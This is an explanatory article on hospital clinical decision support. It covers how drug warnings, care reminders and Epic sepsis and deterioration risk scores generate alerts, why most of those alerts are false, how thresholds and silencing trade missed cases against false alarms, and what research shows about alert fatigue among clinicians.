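# Alert fatigue, trust in risk scores and the division of work between software and caregivers in clinical decision support

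## How an alert reaches a caregiver

Clinical decision support is software that gives caregivers information or advice about a specific patient. In a hospital it usually runs inside the electronic health record, the system staff use to record a patient's condition, order drugs and tests, and read results. The software compares the patient's data with medical rules or with patterns from past patients. When it finds a match, it sends a nurse, doctor or pharmacist a message about that patient, called an alert.

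Researchers built the first clinical decision support systems in the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes how they connected poorly with other hospital software, took a lot of time to use and often stayed in universities. Electronic records changed that, and drug-safety warnings are now among the most common forms of decision support. Predictive software has also spread. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses 2025 survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals to estimate that 70% of hospitals use software to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and that 54% use AI for clinical decision support.

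### Three kinds of alert

A hypothetical 76-year-old woman with pneumonia and a recorded penicillin allergy is admitted to a general ward. Within two days, she could set off three quite different alerts.

When a doctor orders amoxicillin, a penicillin, for a patient who is allergic to penicillin, a drug-safety warning appears before the order goes through. Such warnings also cover drug interactions, wrong doses and duplicate prescriptions. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai checked about 2.6 million outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024 and flagged 123,914 of them, just under 5%.

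Some alerts remind staff of overdue care, for example when nobody has assessed a patient's risk of venous thromboembolism (VTE), a blood clot in a vein that can travel to the lungs, a day after admission. The software needs little more than a clock and a list of finished tasks. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and application of a smart hospital platform-based VTE risk management system*, describe such a reminder at a hospital in Changzhou, China. A yellow box reading "Bed X requires VTE assessment" stays in the corner of staff screens until someone completes the assessment.

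When a patient's breathing quickens, a risk score may flag the patient as likely to need intensive care or to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic records, supplies two widely used scores, the Epic Sepsis Model and the Epic Deterioration Index. Hundreds of hospitals use the Deterioration Index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024).

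Predictions are harder to check than the other two kinds of alert. A doctor can check at once whether the patient has a penicillin allergy, and a nurse can see whether the clot assessment is missing, but nobody can check at the time of the alert whether a patient will deteriorate tonight.

### From the record to the bedside

Stanford Hospital in California built a procedure around the Epic Deterioration Index that shows each step from data to action. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan, and Gallo and colleagues later studied its use on four general medical units.

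If the woman with pneumonia were on one of those units, a nurse would record her pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and the laboratory would add its results. Every 15 minutes the software takes the latest available values of 31 clinical measures and computes a score from 0 to 100. Because the score updates so often, it can look more current than the data behind it. If a nurse last counted the woman's breaths four hours ago, the new score still uses that count.

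The software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches the threshold of 65. The Stanford plan included three kinds of alert: a flag beside the patient's name in the patient list, a banner across the top of her chart when someone opens it, and a message to staff phones the first time she crosses the threshold. The banner and the phone message describe the risk as a 1 in 5 chance of needing intensive care or an emergency team within the next 6 to 18 hours, and they leave out the score. The model did not distinguish well enough among high-risk patients for a 75 to reliably mean more danger than a 68, and the designers did not want staff to read the scores that way.

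Who sees an alert depends on how caregivers work. At Stanford, each team of physicians cares for about 12 patients across several units, and physicians read the record largely on mobile devices. Nurses spend most of the day on one unit. The plan was to alert physicians first and add nurses in a later stage. In the version that Gallo and colleagues studied, both the nurse and the physician received alerts.

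Whoever responds goes to the bedside and judges whether the alert fits the patient. The nurse and physician then hold a huddle, a short meeting with a checklist. They agree on the likely reason for deterioration and check vital signs, oxygen needs, intravenous access and resuscitation status. They also decide on any changes in care and what to do if the patient gets worse. One of them documents the result.

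The alert prompted staff to consider preventive steps, but the software ordered none itself and required no particular one. The huddle might therefore end in a call to a critical care specialist, precautions against choking, or no change in care. Even with a good score, a late measurement or an unread alert on a phone is enough to keep staff from acting in time.

### Fixed rules and statistical models

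The amoxicillin warning comes from a fixed rule: "if the order contains a penicillin and the allergy list includes penicillin, then warn". A person writes such a rule, and other people can read, dispute and change it. Changes can have large effects. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the dosage rule for a steroid nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Flags for wrong doses of the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May.

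A statistical model takes its weights from the records of past patients. The Epic Deterioration Index uses a form of logistic regression. In basic logistic regression, the software multiplies each measure *x* by a weight *b*, adds the products to a constant, *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ, and converts the sum into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Epic reports the index on a scale of 0 to 100, which is easy to mistake for a percentage. At Stanford, patients who scored 65 or higher had about a 20% chance of the events in question.

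A model that combines many measures can pick out patients whom separate limits miss. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019) lists typical criteria for calling an emergency team, including a heart rate over 140, a breathing rate over 28 and a systolic blood pressure under 90. A patient at 135, 27 and 95 meets none of these criteria, although the three values together are worrying. Before machine learning, hospitals partly solved this problem by scoring vital signs. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to a 1997 paper chart, on which nurses turned vital signs into points and added them up. Electronic versions calculate the total automatically.

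More complex models make it harder for staff to see why a patient scored high. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, for instance, describes the current Epic Sepsis Model as a combination of many decision trees that draws on diagnoses, laboratory values, nursing assessments and drugs given. Staff cannot trace a high score to a single rule, as they could with a warning triggered by a penicillin allergy.

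### Interrupting, displaying and blocking

Any of these alerts can be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert stops the user's work until the user answers it. A passive alert, such as the flag in Stanford's patient list, appears in the record and requires no answer. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, of which 56 used only interruptive alerts and four used only passive ones. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), junior doctors in Australia said that alerts popped up when they ordered drugs, opened a patient's chart, or even opened the record system.

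The most forceful form is the hard stop, which blocks an order or the next step. Some hard stops lift once the user has taken a required action, such as consulting a pharmacist, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains. The Shanghai system has three levels of force:

- At the reminder level, the physician sees a notice and can issue the prescription unchanged. The hospital withheld 1% of these prescriptions.
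- At the warning level, the physician must revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it. The hospital withheld 54%.
- At the mandatory level, the physician must revise it. The hospital withheld 97%.

The gaps are wide, but they do not measure the effect of force alone, because different problems went to different levels.

The University of Michigan's hospitals come closer to a test because they switched a hard stop on, off and on again. Bahl, Moote and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support*, followed 223,405 inpatients from 2008 to 2016. When clot-risk assessment became mandatory, the share of patients with orders for the recommended prevention rose by about 11 percentage points. It fell by about 11 points when assessment became voluntary again, but the hospital changed its whole record system at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. Restoring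 the hard stop a year later made almost no difference, as the rate had already climbed during the voluntary period. Even when staff completed the assessment, the risk level they entered matched the level computed from other hospital data in only about half of patients, and most mismatches were too low.

Blocking a prescription can also harm patients. Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a near-hard stop on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. The researchers ended the trial early after some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others came off warfarin by mistake.

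Alarms are different from alerts. An alarm is a sound or light from a bedside device, such as a heart monitor, and it reaches whoever is near enough to hear or see it. Alarms can be far more numerous than alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) cites a study in which the monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million warnings in one month. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, so a count of "alerts" may be a count of monitor alarms.

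### Counting right and wrong alerts

Four measures describe how an alert performs and how staff respond to it. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 ward patients, 40 of whom deteriorate.

| | Deteriorates | Does not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert (24 of 40, or 60%). Specificity is the share of other patients who do not (864 of 960, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct (24 of 120, or 20%). A nurse's experience of the alerts reflects the PPV, because she sees the 120 alerts but not the 864 cases in which the software correctly sent none.

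Staff override an alert when they dismiss it without doing what it advises. Suppose they override 90 of the 120 alerts, and 84 of those 90 patients stay well. The override rate is 75%, but only six of the overridden alerts were for patients who later deteriorated. The rate alone is not enough to tell good judgement from neglect. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, but the reason they chose most often was that they had noted the problem and would take precautions.

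Stanford tested its score on 6,232 hospital stays before using it, and 152 of those stays included an emergency team call or an unplanned move to intensive care. The area under the curve was 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a 70% chance of scoring higher than one who does not. Random scores would give 50%. At the threshold of 65, PPV was 20%, so about four in five alerts were false. Sensitivity was also 20%, so the score missed about four in five events, and a nurse cannot take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe.

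### Who may decide what

The bedside nurse sees the patient most and enters much of the data. A nurse can reassess the patient, call the physician and summon help, but has limited authority to start treatment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires US hospitals to give drugs on the orders of the practitioners responsible for the patient, or under standing orders and protocols that meet set conditions. Without such a standing order or protocol, a nurse who agrees with a sepsis alert must get a practitioner to order the antibiotic.

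The prescriber, usually a doctor, can order, change or stop treatment and can override any alert except a hard stop. Pharmacists check prescriptions and can challenge them, though their powers vary by hospital. In Shanghai, a pharmacist who is online reviews the reasons that physicians give for ignoring a warning. If the pharmacist does not answer within 30 seconds, the prescription goes out. If the pharmacist disapproves, the physician can still insist by documenting a reason, and physicians did so in 60 of 220 cases.

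A rapid response team assesses and treats ward patients at the bedside when they are getting worse, before their hearts stop. It typically consists of a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist, with a physician as backup. Any staff member may call the team, and some hospitals also let patients and families call it. Serious concern is enough reason to call, even without an abnormal measurement. PSNet's *Triggers for emergency team activation* (2010) summarises a multicentre study in which staff concern, usually the bedside nurse's, was the most common reason for a call.

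A risk score is therefore added to a ward where people already watch for deterioration and have ways to act on it. Whether it helps them depends on three things. The first is how many alerts, and how many false ones, caregivers can receive before they stop giving them proper attention, which hospitals call alert fatigue. The second is how far clinicians should rely on a score that conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The third is which decisions should be made by software and which by people, and who does the extra work and takes the blame when the arrangement fails.

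## Why most alerts are false

A risk score can rank patients well and still set off mostly false alerts, because few of the patients it covers develop the condition. Sepsis occurs in only a few of every hundred hospital stays. Even a modest error rate among the other stays produces more false alerts than true ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients or stays in which the event occurs:

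PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. Between August and October 2024, the software scored patients in 31,951 stays without showing staff the results. The researchers counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Sepsis prevalence was 3.3%, sensitivity 62% and specificity 87.6%.

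In 1,000 such stays, 33 patients develop sepsis and 967 do not. The model flags 62% of the 33, which gives about 20 true alerts. It also flags 12.4% of the 967, which gives about 120 false ones. Staff therefore receive about 140 alerts, and one in seven is true.

Even if the model caught every case of sepsis at the same specificity, still only 33 of 153 alerts, or 22%, would be true. For half the alerts to be true at the present sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 98%. Models can reach that level, but usually by missing more patients. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model with a specificity of 97.7% that caught only 26.6% of deterioration events. Because prevalence was 2.8%, it still produced about three false alerts for every true one.

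A model can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. At Tufts, an alert raised the probability that a patient had sepsis from 3.3% to 14.5%, which may justify a second look but not the assumption that the patient has sepsis.

Using one threshold for all patients also causes more false alerts among older patients. At Tufts, patients over 69 had sepsis twice as often as the average patient, which on its own should have raised PPV. But older patients also score higher when they do not have sepsis. The model wrongly flagged about a third of them, and PPV in this group was 13.7%, compared with 22.9% among patients under 34.

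### Scoring the same patient many times a day

Like the Deterioration Index, the Epic Sepsis Model computes a new score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Each score is another chance of a false alert. If every score had a 1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, and the scores were independent, a patient without sepsis would have a 62% chance of at least one false alert in a day (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). The true chance is lower because each score reuses most of the data behind the last, so the scores are far from independent, but it still grows with every hour the patient spends in hospital.

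Frequent scoring also shifts the prediction from the whole stay to the next few hours. A patient may have a 3% chance of sepsis during the stay but a much smaller chance in those few hours. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1 in two Houston emergency departments, where the model set off alerts in 7,183 visits in one year. PPV was 31.4% if sepsis at any time during the visit or hospital stay counted, and 7.6% if it had to occur within six hours of the alert. The higher figure also includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which happened in half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis.

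Tuttle and colleagues tested the same scores both ways. In the per-stay test, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The area under the curve was 0.86, and PPV was 14.5%.

The per-prediction test covered each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each hour, it compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The area under the curve fell to 0.62 and PPV to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

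Using only the highest score per stay makes the model look more accurate than it would be in use. Researchers can pick out the eight hours before sepsis only because they know when it began, which caregivers can't know in advance. Those eight hours contain about 32 scores, and a single score of 25 is enough to count the patient as detected. A false alert two days earlier in the same stay isn't counted. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, since half of them left within 4.7 hours, while the median stay with sepsis lasted 6.8 days.

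Scoring every prediction separately can hide how many events a model misses. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2021) describes two hypothetical models that each make ten predictions before every event. The first is right five times out of ten for every event, while the second is right all ten times for half of the events and wrong all ten times for the rest. Both make the same number of correct predictions, but the first catches every event and the second misses half. Once a clinician has acted on one correct alert, a later score that is too low does little harm.

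The drop at Tufts was also unusually large. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, the area under the curve for version 2 fell only from 0.89 per stay to 0.84 per prediction, with the same eight-hour window. Tufts used the general version of the model, while Mass General Brigham had trained it on its own patients. The Tufts researchers also calculated the area under the curve separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, did not improve the model's result.

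### One model at four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency department visits, at four US health systems. To compare the systems fairly, they used the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases. They calculated the number needed to evaluate (1 divided by PPV), which is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case.

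| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Number needed to evaluate, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Number needed to evaluate, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

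Michigan's threshold for sepsis alerts is 14, and Emory's is 37. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it raised its threshold to 37, and lowering Emory's to 14 would give staff there many more alerts.

The number needed to evaluate also depends on what the hospital wants staff to do. If an alert calls someone to the bedside because sepsis may begin within four hours, staff at Michigan must answer 69 alerts to find one case. If it only puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the figure is eight.

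Prevalence does not explain all the differences. MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis rate but a higher PPV, because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of its patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 similarly performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

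Two features of the study make the model look better than it is likely to be in practice. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived.

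### From version 1 to version 2

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time.

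Much of the disagreement with Epic concerned what counts as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis but learns little about the cases they miss. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

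A later Michigan study of version 1 tested whether the model was partly picking up clinicians' own suspicions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to chance, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. An alert after that order may be correct, but it adds little for a clinician who already suspects infection.

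Version 2 followed in 2022. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Documents obtained by STAT show that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*). The 2021 study probably didn't prompt the overhaul. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that work on the new model began in February 2021, four months before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

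The new version is better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and at 60% sensitivity, PPV was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. Version 2 also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Its area under the curve fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (often used to check for sepsis). Mass General Brigham found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, for predictions made before the first lactate order. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1.

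Local tuning means retraining the model on a hospital's own past patients. Epic fixes the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital matches each input to its own records and supplies the training cases. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran the tuned model silently for nearly six months.

Tuning can improve how well the model ranks patients, but PPV also depends on how common sepsis is, which tuning doesn't change. At Mass General Brigham, PPV was 20% at 60% sensitivity and never exceeded 50%, even at very high thresholds. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department, and even a threshold of 18 flagged 36% of the emergency admissions. It is unclear how much of version 2's improvement comes from tuning, because all four systems in the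 larger study had tuned the model and none tested it untuned.

### The dispute over silencing

A high score often stays high, so a system that sent an alert every time it calculated a score above the threshold could alert staff to the same patient dozens of times a day. Silencing suppresses further alerts on a patient for a set period after the first. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) describes an intensive care system that updates its prediction every five minutes but stays silent for 30 minutes after each alert.

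The case for silencing is strongest for patients whose measurements are abnormal but stable. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose breathing is always fast. NEWS2, the vital-sign score that English hospitals use, may flag this patient repeatedly although nothing has changed. Handler and colleagues argue that silencing can often raise PPV without missing more events, because it removes repeated false alerts and keeps the first true one.

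Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals using version 2 temporarily silence alerts after each one fires. In their simulation, an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the total number of alerts. They add that silencing cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate, and the positive predictive value (PPV) stayed low.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts at Tufts for eight hours after one fired, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the silence then hides the alerts closer to onset. The timing at Tufts made this likely, because a silence that started soon after admission covered much of the period in which sepsis began. In the first two hours after admission, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later,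 and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours.

The two findings are compatible, because Wong and colleagues counted alerts while Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the remaining alerts separated patients. The 0.53 figure may also exaggerate the harm. Suppose an alert fires at 2 pm, the system stays silent until 10 pm, and sepsis begins at 9 pm. The 2 pm alert was correct by the study's eight-hour standard. But if the analysis treats the silent hours as negative predictions, it counts them as misses, although staff had already received a warning.

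If a nurse found the patient well at 2 pm and moved on, the high score at 6 pm could have changed her mind, but she never saw it. The length of the silence therefore matters a great deal. In the intensive care system, the first alert came on average two and a half hours before circulatory failure, so a 30-minute silence left time for several more alerts. At Tufts, the median warning before sepsis was two hours, so an eight-hour silence usually left no time for another.

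### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts and more missed patients. Joshi and colleagues built a deterioration model for an English hospital and reported a positive predictive value of 60% for its red alerts, compared with 16% for NEWS2 scores of 7 or more. The stricter threshold probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers set the red alert at 80, and a score of 20 on their model already performed about as well as a NEWS2 score of 7.

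The right balance depends on how much good a true alert does and how much harm a false one does. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has sepsis or is about to develop it. Let *B* be the benefit of sending an alert when this is so, and *H* the harm of sending one when it is not. An alert is worth sending when its expected benefit is at least as large as its expected harm:

*p* × *B* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *H*

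Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *B* gives *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ≥ *H* ÷ *B*. The lowest chance that justifies an alert is therefore

*p*\* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

If a true alert does 19 times as much good as a false alert does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The same formula gives the ratio if the threshold is known. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

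The formula requires a probability. The sepsis score, like the Deterioration Index, is not a probability, so a hospital must first find out how often patients with each sepsis score develop sepsis. PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, including patients with very high scores, so it differs from *p*\*, which applies to a patient who only just reaches the threshold.

Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to judge the model as a whole. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of a trader who buys in one currency and sells in another. True alerts are income, false alerts are costs, and the threshold sets the exchange rate between them. For *n* patients,

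net benefit = (true alerts ÷ *n*) − (false alerts ÷ *n*) × *p*\* ÷ (1 − *p*\*)

The table applies this to the Tufts figures of about 20 true and 120 false alerts per 1,000 stays, and compares using the model with alerting staff to every patient. Sending no alerts has a net benefit of zero.

| Lowest chance of sepsis that justifies an alert | False alerts worth accepting for one true alert | Net benefit of the model, per 1,000 stays | Net benefit of alerting on everyone, per 1,000 stays |
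|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19 | 23 |
| 5% | 19 | 14 | −18 |
| 10% | 9 | 7 | −74 |
| 20% | 4 | −10 | −209 |

A net benefit of 14 means that the model is as useful as a test that found 14 cases per 1,000 stays and raised no false alerts. Staff who would accept 99 false alerts to find one case would do better to check every patient, and staff who would accept only four would do better without the model. At this setting, the model beats both alternatives when the lowest chance of a case that justifies an alert is between about 1.5% and 14.5%.

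In Mass General Brigham's analysis, too, the model had a net benefit only when false alerts did little harm. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing *p*\* from the range where a model does well. A hospital should first decide how many false alerts one true alert is worth, then check whether the model helps at that rate.

### When one false alert weakens the next response

The formula treats every alert as a separate event with a fixed benefit or harm. That assumption fails when alerts repeat, even if they are correct. Handler and colleagues give the example of a cardiac arrest alarm that sounds three times, twice for the same real event and once falsely, so its PPV is 67%. In the example, a hospital committee judges that a repeated correct alarm does a fifth as much harm as a false one. The benefit is then 1 and the total harm 1.2, so benefit makes up only 45% of the two combined.

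More importantly, this calculation omits the effect of a false alert about one patient on other patients, since it can make staff slower to respond to their alerts. Suppose, as before, that a true alert brings 19 units of benefit and a false one does 1 unit of harm, which puts the threshold at 5%. Now suppose that each false alert also lowers the chance that staff act on each of the next 20 true alerts by 0.25 percentage points. The expected loss is 20 × 0.0025 × 19, or 0.95 units. This raises the total harm of a false alert to 1.95 units and the threshold to 1.95 ÷ 20.95, or 9.3%.

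In this invented example, an effect too small to notice in any single case nearly doubles the threshold. The example also shows why a hospital cannot set the threshold for one model in isolation. A nurse who has dismissed ten drug warnings in an hour may pay less attention to the sepsis alert that follows, and the sepsis model's validation study would not measure that loss. To account for it, the hospital would need to know how quickly attention falls as false alerts accumulate.

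## How repeated alerts wear down attention

Clinicians dismiss most alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers disagree about how it arises, and what a hospital should do depends on the cause. If staff have too many alerts to sort through, cutting the number should help. If they have grown used to the look of one alert, a new design might work better. If they have learned that an alert is usually wrong, the hospital has to make it more accurate.

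### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

Overload means that a caregiver has too much to sort through in the time available. Suppose a doctor with 15 minutes for a visit opens a chart and receives six reminders at once. She dismisses all six, including one she would have acted on if it had come alone. If overload is the cause, caregivers should respond less often when alerts arrive together or patients are complicated, and their response rate should recover as soon as the load drops. They should respond to a reminder launched last week no more often than to one launched three years ago.

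Desensitisation means that people respond less to an alert the more they see it, much as they stop hearing a clock tick. If this happens, response should be highest soon after the alert is launched and then decline steadily, even if the alert is accurate and no other alerts appear with it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as competing explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

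Research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms suggests that learned distrust is another cause. People learn from experience how often an alarm is right, and they respond to it about that often. An accurate alert could hold their attention for years, but one that is right one time in seven, like the sepsis alerts in the Tufts study, would lose it once staff had seen enough cases.

If staff respond to an alert less often in the months after launch, they may have stopped noticing it, or they may have learned how often it is wrong. Both can happen at once, and hospital records rarely distinguish between them.

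### Crying wolf in the laboratory

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which 138 students responded to alarms while doing a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that percentage, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered all of them or none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the experiment, adds that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on responses.

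Psychologists call it probability matching when people answer alarms at the same rate as the alarms are true. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The loss would be greater with sepsis alerts. If answering a true alert does 19 times as much good as answering a false one does harm, staff at Tufts should answer all 140 alerts per 1,000 stays. Staff who matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are true would answer one in seven and leave about 17 of the 20 true alerts unanswered.

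Clinicians are usually better placed than the students, because they can check an alert against the chart or the patient. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how much this helps in four experiments with 256 people, using alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no way to check and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. They ignored far fewer when they could check each alarm against other data, even though checking took time away from another task. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but giving participants an additional task did. A nurse can therefore keep answering a fairly inaccurate alert when there is time to take a pulse, but may respond according to how often the alert has been right when eight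 patients are waiting.

False alarms also slow people's responses. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the current Epic sepsis model had a PPV close to 25% or lower.

Unlike students in an experiment, clinicians are responsible for patients, and they seem to consider how serious a danger is as well as how likely it is. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not remember it ever catching a new case. Another clinician there was willing to accept false positives when the danger was serious.

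### A test on 1.27 million reminders

Ancker and colleagues looked for overload and desensitisation in the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about care such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, as well as 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Most reminders popped up when a clinician opened a patient's chart. The typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, by clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders the reminder proposed.

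For each additional reminder per encounter, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning they had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's later appearances if they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

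Clinicians with more patients or more encounters per year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues did. However, yearly totals are a crude measure of pressure, because a doctor who works two frantic days a week has a low total. The records also did not cover interruptions or time pressure.

Time since launch had no clear effect either, but the researchers could follow only six new reminders for long enough to test it. Acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder peaked early and then dropped, but late in the season more patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. These clinicians also received so many reminders already that a new one may never have stood out, in which case any desensitisation had happened before the study began.

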